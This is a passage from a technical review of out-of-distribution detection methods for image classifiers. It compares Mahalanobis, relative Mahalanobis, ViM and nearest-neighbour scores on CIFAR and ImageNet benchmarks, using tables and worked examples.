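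Some of Lee and colleagues' best results depended on information about the novel images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the novel images, the AUROC was 89.9% with MSP, 93.9% with the plain Mahalanobis score and 96.7% with ODIN. Changing the pixels slightly to increase the Mahalanobis score and combining scores from several layers of the network raised the Mahalanobis result to 99.1%. Lee and colleagues tuned both additions on 1,000 known and 1,000 novel images. When they tuned on known images and deliberately distorted copies instead, the AUROC of a CIFAR-100 ResNet on a set of scene photographs fell from 98.2% to 82.3%.

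Fort and colleagues tested CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which the earlier work did not do. They used the plain Mahalanobis score, which uses only the final feature vector and needs no tuning on novel images.

### Score, architecture and pretraining

Fort and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 and got these results with CIFAR-10 as the novel images:

| Network | Type | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
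|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | convolutional | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| BiT R101x3 | convolutional | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| ViT-B | vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| ResNet-50 + ViT-B | hybrid | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | neither | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |

The hybrid, which produced the main result of 96%, feeds the output of a small convolutional network into a vision transformer. Its AUROC with MSP was already 7 points above the earlier best of 85%. Switching to Mahalanobis distance added another 4, so most of the improvement didn't require a new score.

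The architecture mattered even among networks with similar accuracy. BiT R101x3 was slightly more accurate than ViT-B on the known classes, but its AUROC was 5 points lower with Mahalanobis and 8 points lower with MSP. Attention doesn't seem to be the reason, because MLP-Mixer has no attention and came very close to ViT-B. Fort and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps transformers and MLP-Mixer more than BiT. That may be true, but the results can't establish it without versions of the same networks that weren't pretrained.

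Pretraining labels probably helped as well. A ViT-B pretrained without labels, by a method called DINO, had an AUROC of 88.8% after fine-tuning, which was still better than the earlier best. Fort and colleagues compared it with the label-pretrained ViT-B, whose fine-tuning they stopped early, when its accuracy on the known classes was about the same as the DINO model's. The label-pretrained model reached 93.1%. The two pretraining methods also differ in other ways, which may account for some of the 4-point difference.

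ImageNet-21K contains cats, trucks and other things from the CIFAR-10 list, an overlap whose effect the NINCO experiments measure.

Further fine-tuning and larger networks also improved detection. The fully fine-tuned ViT-B was 2 points more accurate than the early-stopped one, and its AUROC was 2.5 points higher. A larger vision transformer, ViT-L, reached an accuracy of 94.7% and an AUROC of 98.0%. But accuracy on the known classes does not reliably predict detection performance across architectures, as the BiT R101x3 result shows.

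Even with an AUROC of 96%, the hybrid with Mahalanobis distance would reject 18.7% of the known images at the threshold that catches 95% of the novel ones. With MSP, it would reject 37.7%, so the choice of score makes a bigger practical difference than the 4-point gap in AUROC suggests.

When the roles were reversed and CIFAR-10 supplied the known classes, the hybrid's AUROC was 98.5% with Mahalanobis distance and 97.8% with MSP. The gap was much larger for BiT R50x1, which reached 95.5% with Mahalanobis and 85.9% with MSP. The two scores had been almost equal on that network when CIFAR-100 supplied the known classes. The advantage of Mahalanobis distance over MSP therefore depends on both the network and the known classes, even with the same pretraining data.

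### Detection with images or names of the novel classes

The results so far used no information about the novel classes after pretraining. Fort and colleagues also tested detection with a few images of each novel class available. This could be realistic for a system that people regularly retrain, since they could add the unfamiliar images it had already encountered.

They froze the hybrid network and trained a new linear classifier on its feature vectors, with 110 classes instead of 100. The score was the total probability of the 100 known classes. With just one image per novel class, the ten novel images would have had almost no influence on training, so they repeated each of them many times. The number of repetitions was

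$$\frac{50{,}000 \text{ known images}}{10 \text{ novel images}} \times \frac{10 \text{ novel classes}}{100 \text{ known classes}} = 500$$

Each novel class then had as much weight as a known class with its 500 training images.

| Images per novel class | AUROC without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 | AUROC with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 92.9% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 99.2% |
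| 10 | 95.7% | 99.46% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.7% |

One image per class raised the fine-tuned network's AUROC from 96.2% to 98.7%, so the features must have contained information about the novel images that the Mahalanobis score did not use. A similar classifier in Li and colleagues' ImageNet-1K tests could not separate the harder sets cleanly.

Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 made a big difference here, probably because it gathers images of the same class into tight clusters, so a single example is enough to roughly locate the rest of its class. The fine-tuned network performed about as well when the novel images shared one label as when they had their ten separate labels.

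But this is an easier problem than detecting unknown classes. The test images came from the same ten classes as the examples, so a detector could do well by learning to recognize cats and trucks. The 98.7% doesn't measure how well it would detect a class it had seen no examples of.

Fort and colleagues also used the names of the novel classes. CLIP turns images and text into vectors and can measure how well a phrase fits a picture. They compared each image with the names of the 100 known classes and the 10 novel classes, applied softmax to the 110 similarities and added up the probabilities of the known classes. They didn't train CLIP on any CIFAR images.

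This gave an AUROC of 94.7%, compared with 69.5% for CLIP with only the known names. Reversing the roles of the two datasets also gives 94.7%, but this isn't further evidence that the method works. The probabilities of the two groups of names always add up to 100%, so swapping known and novel reverses the ranking and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

The actual names of the new classes seem to matter. When Fort and colleagues replaced them with phrases such as "the opposite of" followed by a known name, the AUROC was only 61.4%, lower than with no extra phrases. Someone building a real system would rarely know the names of everything it might encounter, so some methods in the 2026 tests use a broad list of "negative labels" instead.

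The main results on this pair, sorted by how much the detector knew about the novel classes, are:

| Information about the novel classes | Network and score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| none | CLIP, known names only | 69.5% |
| none | fine-tuned hybrid, MSP | 92.1% |
| none | fine-tuned hybrid, Mahalanobis | 96.2% |
| ten names | CLIP, known and novel names | 94.7% |
| one image per class | fine-tuned hybrid, new linear classifier | 98.7% |
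| ten images per class | fine-tuned hybrid, new linear classifier | 99.46% |

"None" here ignores whatever the networks learned about these classes in pretraining.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance did much worse on networks that lacked pretraining, fine-tuning or both. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, trained only on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC was 74.9%, 5 points below that of MSP.

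They traced the problem to directions in the feature space that have little to do with class. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums over all directions, each rescaled by its variance. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, CIFAR-10 images lay clearly farther from the known classes than CIFAR-100 images did. In the remaining directions, the two groups lay about equally far away, but those directions contributed a large part of the sum.

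Ren and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a simulation. Two known classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first of 1,024 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The novel points were centered at −3 and 3, and all the points followed the same distribution in the other 1,023 dimensions. A typical novel point was 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first dimension, which added 64 to its squared distance. But the other dimensions added about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. As a result, the AUROC was only 83.1%, though the first dimension alone would have separated the groups perfectly.

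Their solution is to subtract a second distance. They fit one Gaussian to all training images, ignoring the labels, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The relative distance to class $k$ is

$$\text{RMD}_k(x) = \text{MD}_k(x) - \text{MD}_0(x)$$

where $\text{MD}_k$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $k$ and $\text{MD}_0$ is the squared distance to $\mu_0$, rescaled by $\Sigma_0$. The score is the negative of the smallest relative distance. It measures how much better the nearest class explains the features than a general description of the training images does. If a feature varies in the same way in every class, it contributes equally to both distances and cancels out. In the simulation, this raised the AUROC to 100%.

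A simple example has two known classes of equal size, bus and fox, with means (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Each class has a variance of 1 in both directions and no correlation, so its covariance is the identity matrix. The horizontal direction separates the classes, and the vertical direction might be brightness. The two classes together have a mean of (0, 0) and a vertical variance of 1, but their horizontal variance is $1 + 3^2 = 10$ because each class mean is 3 away from the overall mean.

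| Point | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to all training images | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | $0^2 + 3^2 = 9$ | $3^2/10 + 3^2/1 = 9.9$ | −0.9 |
| (0, 0) | $3^2 + 0^2 = 9$ | 0 | 9 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance gives the two points the same score. Relative distance scores (3, 3) as familiar, because it is just an unusually bright bus, and (0, 0) as unfamiliar, because it lies halfway between a bus and a fox. This ranking is probably better for near-distribution images.

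It can also go wrong. For any point $(a, b)$, the relative distance is

$$(|a|-3)^2 + b^2 - \frac{a^2}{10} - b^2 = (|a|-3)^2 - \frac{a^2}{10}$$

The relative distance doesn't depend on the vertical coordinate $b$, so a point at (3, 30) gets the same relative distance as a perfectly average bus, even though its plain squared distance is 900. If a novel image is unusual only in ways that don't distinguish the known classes, the relative score won't detect it.

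Ren and colleagues got the following AUROCs with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the novel ones:

| Network | Plain Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained on CIFAR-100 only | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| ViT-B, pretrained, not fine-tuned | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| BiT R50x1, pretrained and fine-tuned | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| ViT-B, pretrained and fine-tuned | 94.4% | 93.1% |

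The gains were large on the networks without fine-tuning, but relative distance was slightly worse than plain Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned ViT-B. It was also worse on that network with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, scoring 98.8% against 99.9%. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning leaves few features unrelated to the classes. There would then be little noise to remove, and the subtraction might remove something useful. On the Wide ResNet, the gain mostly made up for the weakness of plain Mahalanobis distance, since MSP scored 80.1%, less than a point below relative distance.

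They also report results for BiT without fine-tuning, but these are identical to the fine-tuned results, 81.4% and 84.6%, which looks like a copying error. The numbers probably come from the fine-tuned network, because Fort and colleagues got 81.7% for plain Mahalanobis on a fine-tuned network of the same kind.

Two other results support their explanation of why the plain distance fails. When they used only the directions with the largest variance on the Wide ResNet, the AUROC peaked at 79.7% with 76 directions and fell as they added more. A real system couldn't have chosen 76 in advance, because they found it by comparing results on the test images, but the fall is still evidence that the added directions hurt detection. The distance to all training images, $\text{MD}_0$, had an AUROC of only 52.9% alone, so subtracting it removed little information about which images were novel.

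*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports a similar weakness on another convolutional network, a ResNet-18, where plain Mahalanobis distance performed poorly on OpenOOD's near-distribution tests. Adjusting the covariance improved both the plain and the relative score, which suggests that the relative score's subtraction doesn't fix every problem with the covariance.

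### From 100 classes to 1,000

Good results on CIFAR-100 may not carry over to ImageNet-1K, which has ten times as many classes and much larger images. Fort and colleagues ran one test at that scale, fine-tuning a pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet-1K and using scenes from Places365 as the novel images. MaxLogit had the highest AUROC at 89.4%, followed by Mahalanobis at 87.4% and MSP at 82.8%.

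Mahalanobis distance still beat MSP but lost to MaxLogit, an even simpler score. The paper does not report MaxLogit for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, so it might have beaten Mahalanobis distance there too. The scenes are less similar to the known classes than images in a near-distribution test should be, so this result is weak evidence of how the scores would rank on images like those in ImageNet-O.

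The relative score may also behave differently with more classes. Once the features have been rescaled by the shared covariance, every direction in which the class means do not differ cancels out of the score. The means of 100 classes can differ in at most 99 independent directions, so for a vision transformer with 768 features, at least 669 directions cancel. With 1,000 classes, the means can differ in all 768 directions, so none has to cancel. The subtraction could still reduce the weight of the less useful directions, but we can't tell from the CIFAR results by how much.

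Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that the best scores differed between networks. They compared about twenty scores on a convolutional VGG-13 trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer. On near-distribution images, energy, MaxLogit and a score that combines energy with nearest neighbors did best on the VGG-13. On the vision transformer, the best were GradNorm, which uses the size of the gradients in the final layer, and a score based on how well a compact model of the training features can reconstruct those of a new image. They do not single out Mahalanobis distance for either network.

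They attribute this partly to the images of each class clustering less tightly around their mean on the fine-tuned vision transformer. The class means also matched the weights of the final layer less closely, so similarity to a class mean was a less reliable guide. This may be compatible with the strong Mahalanobis results above, because Fort and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance only with MSP on CIFAR, and a score can beat MSP comfortably without being the best of twenty. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also used a different measure, which counts how often the system accepts a wrong prediction, and excluded known images that the classifier had mislabeled.

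They conclude more broadly that the features matter more than how sophisticated the score is. The CIFAR-100 results fit this fairly well. Replacing BiT R50x1 with ViT-B raised the AUROC by 14 points with Mahalanobis distance and 11 with MSP, while replacing MSP with Mahalanobis added at most about 6 points on any of the five networks. But the VGG-13 and the vision transformer differed in both architecture and pretraining, so comparing them can't show which difference changed the ranking of the scores.

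Their largest set of known classes had only 200 classes, so their results don't answer the question for ImageNet-1K either. They note that earlier researchers had numerical problems when computing Mahalanobis distance with 1,000 classes. Even when the computation works, the length of the feature vectors can distort the distances, so some later ImageNet tests normalize the features first.

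## ImageNet-O retested in 2022: combining features and logits

Some novel images have unusual feature vectors but ordinary logits, and others have the reverse. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern for a BiT convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1K. On close-up photographs of textures, a simple feature score had an AUROC of 97.7%, while the best score based on logits alone reached 86.9%. On plant photographs from iNaturalist, the feature score fell to 76.8% and the logit score rose to 93.0%.

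The feature score was the residual, which measures how far a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training images' features. The logit score was KL matching, which compares an image's softmax probabilities with the average probabilities for each known class. The two scores also ranked individual images differently. Some novel images were among the least familiar 5% by the residual but in the more familiar half by KL matching, and for others it was the other way around.

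Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines the residual with the energy score. On ImageNet-O, it raised BiT's AUROC from 57.1% with MSP to 83.9%.

### What the final layer leaves out

The final layer multiplies the feature vector $f$ by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class:

$$z = W^\top f + b$$

BiT's feature vector has 2,048 numbers, and there are only 1,000 logits. The features can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. If a T-Rex differs from a triceratops only in those directions, MSP, MaxLogit and energy can't detect the difference.

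An earlier score, null space analysis (NuSA), measures how much of the feature vector lies in the directions that affect the logits. This share should be smaller for novel images. On BiT, NuSA reached an AUROC of 95.5% on textures, below the residual's 97.7%.

This argument depends on the network. A standard vision transformer has 768 features, fewer than its 1,000 logits, so the logits normally contain enough information to reconstruct the whole feature vector. In this network, MSP and energy lose information only when they reduce the logits to one number.

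### Building the extra logit

ViM adds one logit to the classifier's output, for a virtual class that means roughly "none of these". It takes five steps.

The first is to shift the feature vectors so that the constants $b$ disappear from the formula for the logits:

$$h = f - o, \qquad o = -(W^\top)^+ b, \qquad z = W^\top h$$

The symbol $^+$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which gives the best available solution when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. The shift matters because the next step measures everything from the new origin, $o$. (The last equation is exact for BiT but usually only approximate for a network with fewer features than classes.)

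The second step finds the principal subspace, which is spanned by the $D$ directions in which the shifted training features are largest. These directions are the eigenvectors of $H^\top H$ with the $D$ largest eigenvalues, where each row of $H$ contains the shifted features of one training image.

The third step measures the part of a new image's feature vector that lies outside this subspace. With the remaining eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $R$, the residual is

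$$r(x) = \lVert R^\top h \rVert = \sqrt{h^\top R R^\top h}$$

Suppose there are three features and the training images vary mainly in the first two. The principal subspace is then the plane of those two features, and an image at (3, 4, 2) has a residual of 2, its distance from that plane.

The fourth step multiplies the residual by a constant, $\alpha$, to turn it into a logit. Without this, the residual might be so small compared with the real logits that softmax would all but ignore it, or so large that it would drown them out. Wang and colleagues divide the average top logit of the training images by their average residual:

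$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_k z_k(x_i)}{\sum_i r(x_i)}$$

They estimate both the subspace and $\alpha$ from 200,000 random training images. This requires no novel images and, unlike Mahalanobis distance, no class labels.

The last step is softmax over the real logits and the extra one. The probability of the virtual class is

$$p_0(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k} + e^{\alpha r(x)}}$$

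A higher $p_0$ means less familiar, so the score needs a change of sign. Taking the logarithm of $1/p_0 - 1$ gives the same ranking in a simpler form, with higher meaning more familiar:

$$s(x) = \text{Energy}(x) - \alpha\, r(x)$$

ViM is therefore the energy score with a penalty for features outside the principal subspace. For an image with logits (6, 1, 1), whose energy is 6.01, and a scaling constant of 3, different residuals would give these results:

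| Residual | Virtual logit | Probability of virtual class | Energy minus virtual logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 4.51 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.95 | −2.99 |

A probability of 0.50 does not mean the image has an even chance of being novel. If, for example, the average training image had a top logit of 6 and a residual of 2, the constant would be 3, and the middle row would describe an ordinary known image.

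In the earlier example, a T-Rex has logits (10, 3, 3) and a half-hidden triceratops has logits (6, 1, 1). Energy ranks them in the wrong order, scoring the T-Rex 10.00 and the triceratops 6.01. With $\alpha = 3$, ViM's penalty reverses the order if the T-Rex's residual is at least 1.33 larger than the triceratops's.

Choosing $D$, the number of directions to keep, takes judgment. If it is too small, the residual includes directions in which known images vary a lot, and if it is too large, few directions are left for detecting new classes. Wang and colleagues reasoned that each class might need one direction, so they set $D$ to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features. For smaller feature vectors they suggest between a third and two thirds of the number of features, and they used 512. This leaves 1,048 directions in the residual on BiT and 256 on a standard vision transformer. Performance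 changed little over a wide range of $D$ on both networks.

They chose $\alpha$ to give the features and logits equal importance, and multiplying it by other factors generally didn't improve the results. But two terms with equal averages can still affect the ranking unequally. If the residual were nearly the same for every image, it would lower all the scores by a similar amount, and the ranking would depend almost entirely on energy.

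*GEN* (2023) multiplies the residual by a score based on the largest softmax probabilities. This avoids the constant because rescaling one factor of a product doesn't change the ranking. Across six networks and four sets of novel images, this score's AUROC averaged 90.6%, compared with 90.5% for ViM, so the benefit of combining the two kinds of information doesn't depend on ViM's formula.

### Results on BiT

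Wang and colleagues compared nine scores, all with the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as the known ones. Beside ImageNet-O, they used textures, the iNaturalist plants and OpenImage-O, which consists of 17,632 everyday photographs. For OpenImage-O, at least two people checked each photograph against the ten known classes that a classifier considered most likely. OpenOOD v1.5 lists all three of these sets as far-distribution. The results for the main scores on BiT were:

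| Score | ImageNet-O AUROC | ImageNet-O FPR95 | OpenImage-O AUROC | iNaturalist AUROC | Textures AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.1% | 96.9% | 84.2% | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| MaxLogit | 63.0% | 96.9% | 85.7% | 86.8% | 81.7% |
| Energy | 63.6% | 96.4% | 84.8% | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.4% | 70.1% | 83.1% | 85.7% | 97.3% |
| Residual | 81.6% | 65.5% | 80.6% | 76.8% | 97.7% |
| ViM | 83.9% | 61.5% | 91.5% | 89.3% | 98.9% |

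All three logit scores had an FPR95 above 95% on ImageNet-O, slightly worse than guessing. ViM lowered it to 61.5%, a big improvement, but would still let through most of the novel images.

These AUROCs aren't directly comparable to the AUPRs that Hendrycks and colleagues published for ImageNet-O, because both the measure and the known images differ. The known images here are the 50,000 validation images of all 1,000 classes, instead of those of only 200 classes. This change alone would lower the AUPR expected by chance from 16.67% to 3.8% (2,000 out of 52,000).

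On ImageNet-O, the residual alone did only 2 points worse than ViM, so it accounts for almost all of ViM's advantage over energy. Combining the residual with energy helped more on OpenImage-O, where ViM beat each of them by at least 6 points. On iNaturalist, ViM came third of the nine scores, behind KL matching and ReAct, a score that cuts off extreme feature values before computing energy.

### Vision transformers and other networks

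On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, the scores were much closer together:

| Score | ImageNet-O AUROC | ImageNet-O FPR95 | OpenImage-O AUROC | iNaturalist AUROC | Textures AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.9% | 64.9% | 92.5% | 96.1% | 87.1% |
| MaxLogit | 89.9% | 44.2% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 93.0% |
| Energy | 90.5% | 41.3% | 97.1% | 98.7% | 93.4% |
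| Mahalanobis | 92.8% | 37.0% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 94.2% |
| Residual | 88.2% | 47.9% | 92.7% | 98.6% | 92.2% |
| ViM | 92.6% | 36.8% | 97.6% | 99.4% | 95.3% |

Mahalanobis distance and ViM were almost tied. The residual had beaten energy by 18 points on ImageNet-O with BiT, but here it was 2 points worse than energy, and it was also worse on the far sets.

Wang and colleagues also report that ViM took 0.18 seconds to score ImageNet-O once the features were available, compared with 244 seconds for Mahalanobis distance. Most of that gap probably comes from the implementation. Since all classes share one covariance matrix, an implementation can rescale the features once and then quickly compute the distances to all the class means.

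The remaining four networks were RepVGG and ResNet-50d, which are convolutional, and Swin and DeiT, which are transformers. Of these, only Swin had pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Wang and colleagues give these results on ImageNet-O, with AUROC first and FPR95 second:

| Score | RepVGG | ResNet-50d | Swin | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.7% / 91.3% | 56.1% / 93.9% | 79.0% / 63.7% | 63.7% / 87.2% |
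| MaxLogit | 62.9% / 89.9% | 54.4% / 92.7% | 81.3% / 51.5% | 61.4% / 83.7% |
| Energy | 63.4% / 87.8% | 54.0% / 90.1% | 82.3% / 45.7% | 60.6% / 82.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.7% / 81.8% | 80.2% / 76.0% | 85.5% / 73.6% | 76.0% / 90.3% |
| Residual | 75.1% / 79.8% | 81.2% / 72.9% | 86.7% / 68.6% | 74.5% / 91.3% |
| ViM | 76.9% / 79.1% | 81.0% / 74.8% | 88.8% / 59.2% | 75.3% / 89.4% |

The ViM paper's table gives ViM's AUROC on DeiT as 95.3%, which must be a misprint. The row's reported average is correct only if the figure is 75.3%, and *GEN* also reports 75.3% for a rerun of the same experiment. With this correction, Mahalanobis distance, rather than ViM, has the highest AUROC on DeiT.

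ViM had the highest AUROC on ImageNet-O with BiT, RepVGG and Swin, the residual score with ResNet-50d, and Mahalanobis distance with ViT-B/16 and DeiT. ViM was never more than 0.7 points behind the best score. This supports Wang and colleagues' claim that ViM works across architectures, at least for AUROC.

FPR95 gives a different ranking from AUROC on Swin and DeiT. On Swin, ViM accepted 59.2% of the novel images and plain energy 45.7%, even though ViM's AUROC was 6 points higher. On DeiT, ViM's AUROC was 15 points higher than energy's, but its FPR95 was still worse. This is probably because a small share of the known images have very unusual features on these networks, so accepting 95% of the known images requires lowering the threshold far enough to accept many novel ones.

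The order of the scores also changes on the far sets, mainly with the convolutional networks. With all three, the residual beat MSP on ImageNet-O and textures but lost to it on iNaturalist. With Swin and DeiT, the residual beat MSP on all four sets. So the pattern that motivated ViM, in which features work best on some sets and logits on others, is clearer with BiT than with the transformers.

The number of features doesn't explain these differences. ViT-B/16 and DeiT both have 768 features, fewer than they have logits. The residual was no better than energy on ViT-B/16, but with DeiT it beat energy by 14 points on ImageNet-O.

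DeiT and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same architecture, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much training matters. On ImageNet-O, ViT-B/16's AUROC was 18 points higher than DeiT's with MSP and 17 points higher with ViM. Replacing MSP with ViM added less, 11 or 12 points on either network. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K is the obvious explanation for ViT-B/16's advantage, though it also had a different training procedure and larger input images. The overlap between ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-O may account for some of the gain.

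### When a novel class has a small residual

According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, ViM is based on the assumption that the meaningful features of known images lie in the principal subspace, while those of novel images also extend outside it. The features of a photograph of a texture without any object may well extend outside it. It's less clear that those of a T-Rex would, since a network could represent its skin, legs and tail with the same features it uses for triceratops and lizards.

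The principal subspace also contains every weighted sum of its $D$ directions, including combinations that no training image has. A point halfway between a bus and a fox lies in the subspace if both classes do, so its residual is zero. Its Mahalanobis distance would be large because it is far from both class means. ViM could still detect it if its logits were low, but the residual would contribute nothing.

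The average residuals on BiT fit this explanation fairly well. They were 4.7 on iNaturalist, 5.0 on OpenImage-O, 5.2 on ImageNet-O and 8.2 on textures, and the datasets rank in the same order by the residual's AUROC. Wang and colleagues suspect that ViM gained less on iNaturalist because the residuals there are small, and they list this as a limitation. They don't give the average for known images, so we can't tell how unusual a residual of 4.7 is.

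ImageNet-O doesn't look much harder than OpenImage-O when images are scored by the residual. With BiT, the residual had an AUROC of 82% on ImageNet-O and 81% on OpenImage-O, while energy had 64% and 85%. On the other two convolutional networks, the residual's AUROC was only 6 or 7 points lower on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O, while energy's was 20 to 22 points lower.

This is probably largely because ImageNet-O's images were selected by softmax confidence, which put every logit-based score at a disadvantage but didn't select directly for small residuals. ImageNet-O therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of feature scores in detecting novel classes in general.

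The ViM result also conflicts with Ren and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where the high-variance directions of a Wide ResNet separated the two groups and the others mostly added noise. ViM's residual uses only the directions in which training images vary least. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the networks and images were different and Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in low-variance directions, while the residual doesn't. But they suggest that images of similar classes can differ from images of the training classes mainly inside the principal subspace.

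Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, make a similar argument. They say that far images largely fail to activate the feature directions typical of their predicted class, whereas near-distribution images activate them much as known images do. ViM's residual is the same whichever class the network predicts, so it can't check whether an image is unusual for that class in particular. They tested ViM on two near-distribution sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and on the same three far sets as above:

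| Network | MSP, near | Energy, near | ViM, near | ViM, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.5% | 62.4% | 77.0% | 92.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 75.9% | 72.0% | 92.6% |
| Swin-T | 76.8% | 73.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |

ViM did worse than MSP on the near sets with two of the three networks. On ResNet-50, adding the residual to energy made near-distribution detection about 4 points worse but raised the far AUROC from 89.5% to 92.6%. On ViT-B/16, however, ViM's near AUROC was almost 15 points above energy's, so the residual must have carried some information about near-distribution images. Shin and Kim therefore go too far in calling scores of this kind "structurally blind" to these images.

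To look for information the residual misses, they gave each class its own subspace. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. For each known class, they chose the 16 directions that its training images activated most. They then measured how unusual a new image was by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of its predicted class within that class's 16 directions. Unlike the standard Mahalanobis score, this score uses a separate covariance matrix for each class, which is practical because there are only 16 dimensions.

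Adding this distance to ViM at half weight raised its near AUROC to 79.9% on ViT-B/16, 77.4% on ResNet-50 and 78.9% on Swin-T, without lowering the far results. The choice of directions mattered, since adding a distance based on 16 random directions to a version of the Mahalanobis score gave little or no improvement. This is decent evidence that near-distribution images differ from known ones in directions that belong to the predicted class, which ViM doesn't measure separately.

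Part of the gain comes from using two scores instead of one. Adding the new distance to each of 18 existing scores on ViT-B/16 raised the near-OOD AUROC by 6.5 points on average, while adding an existing score in the same way raised it by 3.9 points.

Li and colleagues are more sceptical about combining scores. They added a normalized Mahalanobis score to a normalized MSP and found the sum helped some networks on textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD, a set of novel classes similar to the training classes. ViM didn't consistently beat MSP and Mahalanobis distance in their tests either. They conclude that features and logits often fail on the same images.

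They also tested how much a better choice of directions could help. They used the novel images themselves to select the principal components that worked best for Mahalanobis distance, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. ViM can't do this because it has to choose its directions from known images alone. On a small vision transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so directions chosen for one kind of novel image may be wrong for another.

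## SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD: nearest neighbours and newer scores against the softmax baseline

SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD take their novel images from ImageNet-21K, as ImageNet-O does, but nobody used a classifier's confidence to choose the images. The two datasets therefore allow a fairer comparison between maximum softmax probability (MSP) and later scores.

MSP does better in this comparison than would be expected from its results on ImageNet-O. On a ResNet-50, the activation shaping score beat MSP by 10.5 AUROC points on far-distribution images but by only 0.8 points on SSB-hard. Nearest-neighbour distance was 5 points ahead of MSP on the far images but 13 points behind it on SSB-hard.

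### A large set of similar classes

Vaze and colleagues chose SSB-hard by distance in WordNet. The version in OpenOOD v1.5 has 49,000 images from 980 classes. Zhang and colleagues pair it with NINCO, a hand-checked set of 5,879 images, and average the two AUROCs to get their near-distribution result. Each NINCO image therefore counts about eight times as much as each SSB-hard image, so it helps to look at SSB-hard separately too.

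OpenOOD's near sets are harder by definition, but the definition doesn't determine which scores do best on them. A change in the scores' ranking between the near and far sets would therefore be an empirical finding.

Some scores have adjustable settings. Zhang and colleagues choose them using 5,000 known images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, none of which appear in the final test. This is much better than tuning on the test images, but OpenImage-O is a far-distribution set, so the chosen settings may suit far images better than near ones. MSP has no settings, so this problem doesn't affect it.

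### Distance to the k-th nearest training image

Sun and colleagues proposed the nearest-neighbour score (kNN) in 2022. It first divides each feature vector by its length, so that only the direction matters:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

It then measures the distance from the new image to every training image, sorts the distances and takes the $k$-th smallest. If $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training image, the score is

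$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert \hat f(x) - \hat f(x_{(k)})\rVert$$

With $k=1$, a single odd training image could make a novel image look familiar. A larger $k$ prevents this by requiring several training images nearby.

Unlike Mahalanobis distance, kNN doesn't assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose the training images of scuba divers fall into two equal groups, underwater and on boats, and one feature is close to −3 in the first group and close to 3 in the second. The class mean is 0. If the shared variance is 9, an ordinary underwater photograph has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $3^2/9 = 1$, while an image at 0 has a squared distance of 0 and so counts as more familiar, even though it resembles no training image. Leaving normalization aside, the nearest-neighbour distance is close to 0 for the underwater photograph and about 3 for the image at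 0, so kNN correctly ranks the image at 0 as less familiar.

But kNN fails when a novel class lies among the known ones. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the training classes include triceratops but not T-Rex. A photograph of a T-Rex has features at distances of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45 from its three nearest training images, two triceratops and a lizard. A photograph of a triceratops half hidden behind a tree is unusual for its class, and its three smallest distances are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.62. The T-Rex scores −0.45 and the triceratops −0.62, so kNN wrongly ranks the T-Rex as more likely to belong to a known class. Changing $k$ won't help if training images fill the whole region around the T-Rex.

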